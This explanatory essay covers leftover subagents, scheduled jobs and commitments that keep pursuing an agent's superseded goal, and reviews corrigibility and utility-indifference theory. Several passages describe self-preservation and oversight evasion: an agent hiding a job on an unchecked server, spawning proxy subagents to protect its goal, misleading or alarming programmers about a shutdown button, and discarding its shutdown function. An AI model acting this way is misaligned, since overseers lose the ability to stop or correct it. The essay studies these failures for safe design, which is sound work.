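# Subagents, background processes and commitments that keep pursuing a superseded goal

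## What is left running when an agent's goal is replaced

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Many of those actions start other things, such as further agents, scheduled jobs, orders and contracts. When the people in charge give the agent a new goal, these do not automatically change, and some may keep serving the old goal for hours or months.

For example, a company might use such an agent to buy components. At 9:00 the company tells it to buy part A. The agent starts three subagents to search for suppliers and schedules an hourly job that buys 50 units whenever the price is below 12 euros. It also orders 100 units at 12 euros from a supplier who charges 10% for cancelling, and dispatches a shipment of part A that nobody can recall. At 11:00 the company tells the agent to buy part B instead. The agent switches to part B at once and does the job well,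 but nobody does anything about part A.

| What the agent started | Where the old goal sits | Who can stop it | What stopping costs | At 12:00, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three supplier searches | In the instructions each searching agent received at its start | The purchasing agent, if it kept track of them, or whoever runs the machines | Two hours of searching | All three are still looking for part A and may be asking for quotes |
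| Hourly job | In the scheduler's entry: part A, 50 units, below 12 euros | Anyone with the right to edit the scheduler | Nothing | It buys 50 more units if the price is below 12 euros, for just under 600 euros at most |
| Order for 100 units | In the supplier's order book | The supplier, at the company's request | 120 euros, which is 10% of 1,200 | The order stands and the company owes 1,200 euros |
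| Shipment | In the delivery papers | Nobody | No payment would stop it | It is on its way |

The order looks like the most expensive row in the table, but the hourly job may cost more by the afternoon. If the price stays just below 12 euros a unit, the job runs six more times by 17:00 and buys 300 units for almost 3,600 euros. Deleting the job at 11:01 would prevent these purchases and cost nothing.

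Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave language-model agents a similar task, a procurement project (request quotations, select a vendor, place the order) in which the user cancelled or rearranged steps partway through. Carrying out a cancelled step counted as a "superseded" error. With only the conversation as a guide and step-by-step reasoning switched off, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B met the strict success criterion in 38% of the projects. When a separate program refused any booking that broke the current plan, it succeeded in 98% by that criterion. These scores concern bookings the agent makes after the change, whereas everything listed in the table began before it.

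### The kinds of leftover

Redirection means replacing an agent's goal while the agent is working. The old goal is called the superseded goal. Shutdown is the special case in which the new goal is to stop.

A subagent is any system an agent creates or starts that then chooses its own actions, like the three supplier searches. A background process is a running or scheduled program that continues without further decisions by the agent that started it, like the hourly job that compares a price with 12 euros and buys or does not buy depending on the result. A commitment is an obligation to a third party, or a plan already launched, that can be undone only at a loss or not at all, such as the order and the shipment. Any of these is a leftover if it still serves the superseded goal after redirection. If the company had asked one subagent for a list of reliable metalworking firms, the list might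 be just as useful for part B, and there would be no reason to stop that subagent.

Someone can send a subagent the new goal, and it may adapt its work. By then, it may also have started subagents and jobs of its own that the agent that started it has no record of. A scheduled background job can't adapt to a new goal or start other work, so someone has to edit or delete it.

Changing the parent's goal often doesn't affect a subagent because the subagent has its own copy of the goal. *Quine* (2026) describes a design that runs language-model agents as ordinary operating-system processes. An agent creates a child process with its own mission, then either waits for it to finish or continues working while the child runs in the background. A child whose working memory fills up can restart itself with an empty one, and it keeps the same mission by default. A supplier search built this way could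 lose everything it had found since 9:00 and still be looking for part A.

A separate problem arises when the old goal lingers inside the agent that received the new one. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent drift" for cases where superseded parts of a user's intent still influence the agent's answer or tool use. They turned automatically graded tasks into dialogues in which the user revises some requirements and withdraws others. All eight models did worse in these dialogues than when they received the final task in a single message. In the hardest dialogues, Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 18% of the tasks, against 59% with a single message. Length was not the main reason, since models scored nearly as well in dialogues with as many turns but no revisions as they did with the single message. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes an older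 and cruder case. A simulated fund manager running on GPT-4o-mini was supposed to switch from cutting emissions to maximising profit after 32 steps, but at step 34 it still proposed putting 10 million dollars into a low-emission stock.

Eliminating intent drift entirely would not change the table above, because the purchasing agent in the example already buys part B without error. In practice, though, the two problems interact. An agent that confuses its old and new instructions is a poor judge of which jobs to cancel, and a subagent given the new goal can drift back to the old one.

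### What stopping costs

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by what it takes to undo them. An idempotent action, such as reading a file, doesn't change the outside world. A reversible action has an exact inverse, as creating a file can be undone by deleting it. A compensable action has no exact inverse but can be remedied at a price, such as booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee. An irreversible action has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one. If the user changes the goal midway, the total loss is the price of the remedies plus the work thrown away. For the purchasing agent's order and supplier searches, that comes to 120 euros and two hours of searching. Once the order has gone out, even a more intelligent agent can't reduce the 120 euros. The company could only have reduced it beforehand, by negotiating other terms or having the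 agent order later.

The same paper's rule is to roll back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new goal. Zhai and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal if both kinds of cost grow the further back one goes and only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the new goal. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 on simulated tools, the method did about as well as starting over and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

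Applied to the purchasing agent, the rule can leave the hourly job running. Adding an entry to a scheduler has an exact inverse, so the job counts as reversible and the scan for conflicts skips it. The first conflict the scan finds is the order for 100 units, and the rollback stops just before that order. The agent scheduled the job earlier, so the job stays in place and buys 50 units at 12:00 unless the new plan happens to remove it. The problem seems to be that the classification only fits actions that are over once the agent has taken them. Scheduling the job is reversible at 9:05, but if the 10:00 run buys 50 units, deleting the entry no longer restores the earlier state of the world. The cost formula also has no term for what a leftover does between the change of goal and the moment someone stops it, which could become the largest item in this example.

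### Why leftovers survive

Much of the theory on this question relies on a few concepts from economics and machine learning. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Reward is the number a learning agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the agent's policy to collect more reward over time.

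Suppose the purchasing agent's utility is the number of units of part A bought by 17:00, leaving the order and the shipment aside. The agent expects the company to switch it to part B at 11:00. If the price stays low, the hourly job will contribute 300 units after the switch, unless somebody finds and deletes it, in which case it will contribute none. With an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the job adds 0.8 × 300 = 240 units to the agent's expected utility. Moving it to a server that nobody checks might raise the chance to 95% and the expected contribution to 285 units, so by this measure hiding the job is worth up to 45 units.

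An agent that maximises a utility function ranks outcomes higher when something goes on pursuing its old goal, and in that sense it wants the goal to survive. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system will try to preserve its utility function, because a future in which it maximises something else scores badly by its current function. His standard example is a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave this tendency its current name, goal-content integrity.

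*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) extends the reasoning to subagents. A system can protect itself against damage or destruction by copying itself or by creating "proxy agents which promote their utilities", and it has reason to spread these copies and proxies over different places so that losing any one matters less. On this account, an agent can deliberately set up subagents that will keep pursuing its original goal if it is redirected.

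Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, those an agent pursues for their own sake, so it applies to a purchasing agent only if "buy part A" is a final goal. He notes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns more. If the agent's final goal is to carry out the company's current instructions, "buy part A" is a subgoal, and the argument gives the agent no reason to defend it after 11:00. Bostrom also lists cases in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal. For example, trading partners may refuse to deal with an agent they cannot trust, so an agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. Such an agent would have its own reason to leave the order for part A standing.

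These arguments concern idealised maximisers and do not establish how often a deployed agent behaves this way. They are, however, why researchers think designers have to build in a willingness to be corrected. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, including attempts to alter it or turn it off, and requires that any subagents the agent builds also obey shutdown commands.

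A leftover can also survive because the agent has no reason to remove it. From 11:00, the purchasing agent's utility might count only units of part B. The hourly job that buys part A doesn't affect that count, and deleting it takes a moment the agent could use to buy part B, so if anything the agent does slightly better by leaving the job alone. If both goals happen to draw on one budget, the job uses up money for part B, which gives the agent a reason to delete it. Before 11:00, the agent likewise has no reason to record what it has started or to choose jobs that are easy to cancel.

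*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an incident that resembles this. An agent named Ash, given a monitoring task, started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly named the problems, including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but left both scripts running. Nobody had replaced its goal or told it to stop the scripts, so the case shows only that an agent can describe the problem without acting on it.

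Some older evidence suggests that telling an agent to clear up after its old goal works imperfectly. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio, first for profit as a temporary goal and then to minimise emissions. The models began the second phase with more than 95% of the portfolio in stocks that suited the first goal, and their instructions told them to sell the high-emission ones. Across models and conditions, they erred more by failing to sell old holdings than by making new purchases for the old goal. With no outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost nothing for the old goal, but it kept more of the old stocks the longer the first phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost none of either error. These models are long out of date, and shares are not leftovers in the strict sense, since they take no action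 and bind nobody. Still, the ability to stop an activity seems to be separate from the ability to undo its results.

In the remaining case, the agent tries to stop everything but lacks the means. It may have lost a subagent's identifier, or have permission to create scheduler entries but not to delete them. Work can also continue after a cancellation appears to succeed. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the access token behind the work and sees the local process exit. But a queue at another provider has already accepted a message from that work, and a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a completed transaction. The field calls this a cancellation orphan. The paper's list of things that can carry authority beyond the process that started them includes child processes,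 delegated credentials, timers, webhooks (addresses that trigger an action when another service calls them) and records of failed attempts waiting for a retry.

All three causes can lead to the same purchase at 12:00, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If the agent's utility function favours the old goal, its designers have to change what the agent stands to gain. A stronger lock on the scheduler would become one more problem for the system to solve, as Omohundro said of barriers in general. If the agent has no stake in the outcome, it will not try to get around the lock. The company can give it a reason to clear up, such as an instruction or a penalty for what it leaves behind, or have somebody else do it. If the agent is trying to clear up and failing, better motives will not help. It needs a register of what it has started, permission to stop those things, and a check just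 before money leaves the account.

The purchasing agent's logs would often help to tell the cases apart. If the scheduler rejected a deletion request, the agent probably lacked the means to stop the job. If the agent never sent a request, it may have been indifferent or have lost track of the job. A job that reappears under another name after an administrator deletes it is much more worrying, though a retry script that the agent wrote innocently at 9:00 could leave the same trace.

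## How earlier software dropped a goal together with its subtasks (1980–2011)

Between about 1980 and 2011, researchers in three fields each solved part of this problem. Software agent researchers worked out when a program may give up a goal and whom it must then tell. Computer network researchers found a way for a machine to detect that the work it handed out has ended, and database researchers found a way to reverse steps that have already taken effect.

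### When an agent may give up a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, described how firmly an agent holds a goal by spelling out the conditions under which it can drop it. (They call this firmness "commitment", which here has nothing to do with obligations to third parties.) Their central concept is the persistent goal. In the slightly revised form that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use, an agent x has the persistent goal p for the reason q if:

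- x believes that p is not true now;
- x wants p to be true at some point;
- x goes on wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false.

In symbols, with ◇p for "p is true at some point from now on" and □¬p for "p is never true from now on", the last condition is

UNTIL [BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)] GOAL(x, ◇p).

The agent can be redirected through q, its reason for wanting p. For the purchasing agent, p might be having 100 units of part A in stock and q the company's wish for them, so from 11:00 the agent is free to drop p. The reason can also be another of the agent's own goals, as when it looks for suppliers because it wants to buy. If it stops wanting to buy, it no longer has that reason to search. A single agent recognizes this at once, since the theory gives agents perfect knowledge of their own beliefs and goals. A subagent working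 from its own copy of the goal doesn't have this knowledge of its parent's goals. The definition also permits the agent to stop without requiring it to. It sets only the minimum time the agent must keep wanting p, so an agent that still wanted part A at noon would not violate it.

Levesque and colleagues extended the idea to teams, using the example of two drivers in convoy. One leads until the other knows the way home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, he has to give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even a considerate leader may drive on when the follower pulls over with engine trouble, because he may conclude that the follower now knows the way.

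Treating the pair as a single agent with shared beliefs doesn't work either, because a driver who privately discovers that the goal is impossible has to drop it, while the shared goal would have to last until both drivers recognised this. The paper's solution is to let each member assume less about the other. A member has a "weak goal" p if it still wants p, or if it believes that p is true or will never be true and wants the team to know. In a joint persistent goal, these weak goals last until the members mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q is false. Members mutually believe something when each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on.

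A member who finds that the joint goal has been achieved or is impossible therefore replaces its persistent goal with a new one, to let its partners know. A member who only suspects that its partner has given up must keep working. Levesque and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the partner is obliged to report a futile goal, and that joint work would collapse if everyone quit at the first doubt.

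The definition handles redirection less well than success or failure, because the weak goal has no case for a member who alone has learned that the goal is irrelevant. Read literally, it would require the purchasing agent to keep pursuing part A until its subagents had also heard that the company no longer wants it. Later versions of the theory fix this by adding a case in which the member wants the team to know that q is false. Levesque and colleagues note in a footnote that q could include an expiry date. That might help with a subagent nobody can reach, since the subagent could check the date itself. They otherwise assume that members can always reach each other.

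### Aborting a task and its children

A belief-desire-intention agent is a program that stores beliefs and tasks, and carries out the tasks by choosing from a library of ready-made plans. If one plan fails, the agent can try another. These systems usually had some way of handling failure, but they often dropped a task by deleting it without any clean-up.

In *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2007) distinguished failing a task from aborting it. When a subtask fails, the failure spreads up to its parent, but the task is still needed, so trying again makes sense. Aborting a task removes the need for it, and the abort spreads down to its subtasks. They gave each plan an optional "abort-method", clean-up code that the agent runs if it has to abandon the plan.

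Their example is Alice, who plans to submit a paper to a conference with the help of a software assistant. The assistant has obtained a paper number from a company registry. It is now tracking her writing and, in parallel, waiting for her manager to clear the paper for publication. Alice finds that she can't attend and tells the assistant to abort the submission, which then proceeds as follows:

1. The assistant aborts the submission plan, and with it the plan's two active children: tracking the writing and applying for clearance.
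2. It drops the tracking, which needs no clean-up.
3. It stops waiting for the manager's answer, then runs the clearance plan's abort-method, which tells the manager that Alice no longer needs clearance.
4. Only when no child is active any more does it run the submission plan's own abort-method, which cancels the paper number.
5. The plan reports failure to its parent task. Normally the assistant might now try another plan, but since Alice aborted the task itself, it drops the task.

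To keep this order, the agent labels each running piece of work with a list containing its ancestors' labels, so work labelled [52, 42, 1] is a child of [42, 1]. An abort applies to everything below the point where it starts, and each piece of work waits for its descendants to finish cleaning up before starting its own cleanup.

The first part of this procedure would not stop the purchasing agent's hourly job. It applies only to active children, which are subtasks still executing, and adding an entry to a scheduler takes a moment, so that subtask is over by 11:00. The subtask for the paper number has also finished, and the assistant cancels the number only because a programmer wrote the cancellation into the submission plan's abort-method. Without an abort-method, the agent takes no specific action.

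Thangarajah and colleagues assume that abort-methods never fail, are never themselves aborted, and finish in finite time. They call the first two assumptions pragmatic, since otherwise each clean-up might need its own clean-up, without end. If an abort-method fails, the agent stops running it. A method that hangs would be worse, because the parent would wait for it forever and the paper number would stay registered.

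The 2007 work was a formal specification for a single agent, with implementation still planned. *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, a follow-up by Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, added a way to suspend goals, which suits a company that may want part A again next week.

### Finding out that delegated work is over

Aborting in this way depends on knowing when the children have finished. A single program can keep track of this itself. Across a network, the obvious method of asking every process whether it is idle can give the wrong answer.

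Suppose a parent process P gives one task each to three children, X, Y and Z. Y and Z finish, then X sends Z a further task and goes idle. If P polls the children before that message arrives, all three correctly report that they are idle. Z starts working again when the message arrives.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this with a scheme published in 1980. It covers any computation that starts at one process and spreads as processes send each other work. The receiver of each message must eventually return a signal to the sender. Each process keeps two counts: C, the number of signals it has yet to return, and D, the number it is still waiting to receive. It may send a signal if C is greater than 1, or if C is 1 and D is 0, so it holds back its last signal until it has received every signal it is waiting for. That last signal goes to the process whose message took it out of its neutral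 state, in which both counts are 0.

| Moment | P: D | X: C, D | Y: C, D | Z: C, D | Who is working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P has handed out three tasks | 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | X, Y, Z |
| Y and Z have finished and signalled P | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | X |
| X has sent Z a further task, still in transit | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nobody |
| The message has reached Z | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Z |
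| Z has finished and signalled X | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nobody |
| X has signalled P | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Nobody |

In three of the six rows no process is working, but work remains in only one of those three. P can detect the remaining work because its own count is still 1. X cannot send its last signal while it is waiting for Z, so the message in transit keeps P's count at 1 even though P has no record of that message.

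Dijkstra and Scholten proved that P stops waiting for signals only if the work has ended, and that it always stops eventually once the work has ended. Every process that is still engaged owes a signal to the process that woke it, which must then be engaged as well, and so on back to P. If P is waiting for no signals, no such chain exists and the work is over. Once the work has ended, each further signal reduces the total number owed, so the signalling must stop at some point. When no process other than P may send another signal, each of the others has either C = 0, or C = 1 and D > 0, so C is at most D everywhere. Every missing signal is owed by one process and due to another, so the sum of all the Cs equals the sum of all the Ds, and C must equal D for every process. P owes nothing, so its C is 0, and its D must be 0 too.

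The scheme detects when the work has ended but does not stop it. After redirection, P would still have to send its children an instruction to stop, and the counts would then show when all the work had stopped. P's count shows that a signal is missing but not which descendant is still busy. The proof covers only computations in which each process sends finitely many messages. An hourly job that has no end date and hands out work on each run breaks this condition, and P might wait for it indefinitely. The 2026 proposals for quiescence certificates, which are meant to prove that nothing can still act on withdrawn authority, face the same difficulty with messages in transit.

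### Undoing steps that have taken effect

The results of work remain after the work has stopped. Database researchers faced this problem with transactions, which are groups of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. A transaction's results become permanent when it "commits". Long transactions hold on to the data they use and delay shorter ones. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. The database guarantees either that all of them complete or that compensating transactions make up for the ones that completed.

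In the formal account by Chrysanthis and Ramamritham (1992), in *ACTA*, every step Tᵢ except the last has a compensating step CTᵢ. Each step commits by itself without waiting for the rest. If the saga aborts after step k, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, CTₖ, …, CT₂, CT₁.

A saga might reserve a budget, order parts, book a lorry and accept the delivery. If the company calls it off after the third step, the system cancels the lorry, then the order, then the budget reservation. The fourth step has no compensation, because the whole saga commits when that step does. If the goal changes after the delivery, this mechanism can no longer undo the steps.

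Compensation undoes the meaning of a step but need not restore the database to its earlier state. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer returning goods. The shop may owe a refund or only store credit, depending on its policy. The sale may also have triggered an order to restock the shelf, and someone has to decide whether to cancel that order too. Their method also covers transactions that were correct when they committed but later proved to be mistakes for reasons outside the system, a case close to redirection.

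Their airline example shows what can remain after a successful compensation. A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them reserved, and the system has rejected 10 requests. One customer reserves the last 5 seats, so the system rejects a second customer's request for 3. The first customer then cancels. The database now shows 95 reserved seats and 11 rejections, whereas without the first customer it would show 98 and 10. The cancellation worked as intended, but the second customer still has no seats.

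Korth and colleagues prove that no such trace remains if the compensating operations and the affected transactions' operations give the same result in either order. Adding and subtracting reservations satisfies this condition when there are enough free seats for both customers. The condition fails on a nearly full flight, because the first reservation changes the answer that the second customer gets.

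Some steps have no compensation. Korth and colleagues give dispensing money and firing a missile as examples, and leave such operations out of their analysis. The purchasing agent's shipment is another example. For all other steps, the compensation has to exist before it is needed, and it has to complete once it starts.

### Known and cooperative subtasks

All these methods depend on a designer who knows something about the subtasks in advance. Sagas and abort-methods require somebody to decide beforehand how to reverse or clean up after each kind of step. The members of a joint goal must know who their partners are. Dijkstra and Scholten's scheme requires less knowledge, since no process needs a list of all the others, but the designer must build the counting into everything that can receive work. If a subagent writes a script and starts it on another machine without counting it, no process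 waits for the script's signal, and the parent's count can fall to zero while the script is still buying parts.

These methods also depend on the subtasks cooperating. Levesque and colleagues say explicitly that there is no joint commitment if either party suspects the other's goals, and their theory offers no way to recognise deception. The other methods assume cooperation implicitly, by relying on processes to signal only when the rule allows it and on clean-up code to work. This was mostly reasonable for the programs of the time. They could crash or contain errors, but an abort-method had no goal that keeping its task alive would serve. A subagent that maximises purchases of part A does have such a goal, and it could send its last signal early, so that its parent treated the work as finished while the subagent kept buying.

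## Utility indifference and why it gives no reason to keep subagents stoppable (2010–2017)

From 2010, a few researchers tried to remove an agent's reason to resist redirection. Utility indifference is a correction to an agent's utility function that gives it nothing to gain or lose when people stop it or switch it to another goal. This does much to keep the agent from resisting shutdown, but it also leaves the agent unwilling to give up even a little utility to keep what it starts stoppable.

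Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, begins with a guard ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of defection. A clever AI that wanted to defect would seize the explosives first. If it valued an explosion exactly as highly as a successful defection, it would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan without that step is simpler and has fewer ways to fail.

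To get this indifference, Armstrong makes the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that almost always sets it off. For each world in which the explosives go off, he takes the AI's utility, subtracts its average over all such worlds with the same history up to the event, and adds its average over the worlds with that history in which nothing explodes. The AI's average utility is then the same whether or not the explosives go off. The method appeals largely because the designer doesn't have to understand the AI's utility function, only have access to it.

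### The shutdown model

Soares and colleagues, in the paper that defined corrigibility and that Armstrong co-wrote, examined the idea in a deliberately small model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action a₁, which may include starting subagents.
2. The programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a final action a₂.

The model has two utility functions. U_N is the programmers' first attempt at writing down their goals, and it may be wrong. U_S rewards a safe shutdown. The problem is to combine them into a single function U that satisfies five desiderata:

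1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious candidate for the utility function U equals U_N when nobody presses the shutdown button and U_S when somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 100, shutting down is worth 0, and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing. If misleading them cuts that chance to 10% but lowers the value of normal work to 99, the agent's expected utility rises from 50 to 0.9 × 99 = 89.1. Raising the value of shutting down to 200 reverses the incentive. If alarming the programmers raises the chance of a press to 90% and again lowers the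 value of normal work to 99, expected utility rises from 150 to 189.9. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent unable to reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make the programmers press it.

Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it had the day before. The value therefore has to move with the agent's expectations, which is what the correction achieves:

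U = U_N if nobody presses

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody presses

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the outcomes in which nobody presses, given the first action a₁. This first term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, so it has no reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause a press either. After a press, f is a fixed number that the final action can't change, so the agent takes the action U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

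Before the press, the effect is stranger. The expected value of U after a press is

E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁],

which is also its expected value if nobody presses. If the probability of a press is q, the agent's overall expectation is q times this quantity plus (1 − q) times the same quantity, and q drops out. The agent may know perfectly well that a press is 99% likely, but it chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press.

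Acting this way can make an agent interfere with the button after all. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. If it first builds a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. Armstrong's random event seems to avoid this problem, since he compares worlds in which the coin has already landed the same way. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of evaluating hypothetical cases might also fix it, but they considered the problem with subagents harder.

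### Why the agent picks the job nobody can stop

Suppose the agent's first action is to set up a job in one of two ways. The fixed job is worth 100 under U_N, but it keeps running after a press, which U_S scores at −1000. The stoppable job takes slightly more effort to set up, so it is worth 99 under U_N, but it halts on command, which U_S scores at 0.

| | Fixed job | Stoppable job |
|---|---|---|
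| Value under U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Value under U_S if somebody presses | −1000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 100 − (−1000) = 1100 | 99 − 0 = 99 |
| Corrected value after a press | −1000 + 1100 = 100 | 0 + 99 = 99 |
| Expected value before the press, whatever its probability | 100 | 99 |

The agent picks the fixed job. The loss of 1000 enters the calculation once as damage and again, with the opposite sign, as part of f, so it cancels. The term f fully compensates the agent for any loss after a press, and the agent gives up nothing in return.

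Without the correction, the agent would usually have chosen better. It would value the fixed job at 100 − 1100q and the stoppable job at 99 − 99q, so it would choose the stoppable job once q exceeded 1/1001, or about 0.1%. But the uncorrected agent would also interfere with the button. With the stoppable job running and an even chance of a press, it would give up to 49.5 in expected utility to rule the press out. Caring about what happens after a press gives an agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable and a reason to influence whether the press happens, and the correction removes both.

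Theorem 6 of the paper is the general version. If one first action is better under U_N when nobody presses the button, and another is better under U_S after a press, the agent takes the one that is better under U_N. The sizes of the differences don't matter, so a gain of 0.01 under U_N outweighs a loss of a million under U_S. The paper's example is an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could write the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button. If this takes any extra time or computing power, the agent won't do it, even if machines that keep moving score very badly under U_S.

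The theorem compares any two first actions, so it applies equally to scheduled jobs, contracts, shipments and changes the agent makes to its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, argues that an agent able to rewrite itself won't keep its shutdown function. Removing the function would be disastrous if the button were pressed, but the correction grows to offset the disaster, so the agent has no reason to keep the function. The article credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, and draws the moral "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". In 2010, Armstrong had considered it evident that a self-improving AI would normally replace one indifferent utility function with another, but he added that this was not automatically true and urged great care.

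### Replacing the goal instead of stopping the agent

Nothing in the cancellation depends on the second goal being shutdown. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the correction to an agent that switches from a utility function u to another, v. After the switch, its utility becomes

U = v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch) + C,

where C collects the constants from earlier switches. As in 2010, a random event decides the matter. The signal to switch almost always gets through, but there is a minute chance that something blocks it permanently, and E(u | no switch) refers to that case. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely for u before the switch and purely for v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the switch.

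In the purchasing example, u counts units of part A and v counts units of part B. The agent can set up the hourly purchases as a standing order that nobody can cancel before the evening, and this brings in 300 units of part A by 17:00. A cancellable arrangement takes a little longer to set up and brings in 299. If the company switches to part B at 11:00, the standing order keeps spending the budget and leaves enough for only 40 units of part B. With the cancellable arrangement, the agent could buy 250 of part B.

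After the switch, the standing order is then worth 40 − 40 + 300 = 300, and the cancellable arrangement 250 − 250 + 299 = 299. The agent therefore places the standing order, even if it is almost sure that the company will change its mind. From 11:00, it maximises only part B and would cancel the order if it could, but by then nobody can, and it has given up 210 units of part B for one extra unit of part A.

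Armstrong acknowledges that his agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, and calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug". Indifference requires this behaviour, though he grants that it may still be undesirable. In a footnote, he also accepts that the agent might create subagents without the part that updates their values. This is hard to reconcile with a remark by Soares and colleagues that Armstrong's own version of indifference averts the heavy-machinery failure. The formula above subtracts the new goal's expected value just as f does, and one of Armstrong's lemmas is that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only v. By that lemma, his agent wouldn't make the machines stoppable if doing so set back its current goal at all, and otherwise it would have no preference.

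### Carelessness and intent

An agent can leave behind something that can't be stopped because making it stoppable would have taken extra work, or because the agent wants it to survive redirection. A utility-indifferent agent doesn't have the second motive.

Recall the ordinary maximiser of part A, which gained up to 45 units by moving its hourly job to a server that nobody checks. All of that gain came from the case in which the company switches to part B and somebody looks for the job. The indifferent agent evaluates its plans as if the switch won't go through. In that case nobody has a reason to delete the job, and it buys 300 units wherever it runs. If moving it costs a single unit, the agent leaves it where it is. (If administrators also delete stray jobs when the goal hasn't changed, hiding the job keeps some of its value, and indifference doesn't touch that part.)

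Another of Armstrong's lemmas shows that the agent won't rush to lock in the old goal either. Suppose the agent knows at 10:55 that the company will redirect it at 11:00. It can buy 100 units of part A now, or wait for a lower price at 14:00 and buy 120. An ordinary maximiser would buy at once, or schedule a purchase that would still go through after its goal changed. The indifferent agent prefers 120 to 100, so it waits, and its goal changes before it buys any. This is an improvement for the people in charge, because the agent has no extra reason to sign contracts or launch plans in the last minutes before a change.

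This protection is weak, however. If a server that nobody checks is slightly cheaper, the indifferent agent moves the job there, and the company has as much trouble finding it as if the agent had meant to hide it. A larger problem is that an indifferent agent can create subagents that resist redirection. A helper that only maximises purchases of part A is probably easier to write than one with the correction built in, so the indifferent agent writes that one. The helper has the usual reasons to protect its goal, including the goal-content integrity that Bostrom described, and may well hide its jobs and evade attempts to stop it.

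In his September 2015 post *The subagent problem is really hard*, Armstrong argues that an off button is trivial to install and that designers can motivate an AI to let people press it, but that turning off the original AI achieves little once subagents have taken over its task. Even an AI with a motive to shut itself down has no reason to make its subagents shut down too.

### What a stoppable subagent should cost

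Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between their desiderata. A strict U_N-maximiser would choose the fixed job, because it is worth 1 more. The fifth desideratum requires an agent that maximises U_N before a press, and the fourth requires one that turns the fixed job down. No choice of f can satisfy both if keeping subagents stoppable reduces U_N at all. The paper leaves open how much U_N the agent may give up. Allowing it to give up any amount would be wrong, because it might then spend enormous resources verifying and reverifying that it can shut down.

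A company would probably weigh the odds of changing its mind. If it sees a 10% chance of that, and a fixed contract would then cost it 1000, it should be willing to pay up to 100 for the right to cancel. The indifferent agent can't reason this way because its calculation no longer includes the probability of a change. The later proposals all restore some concern for the second goal, and each has a drawback as a result.

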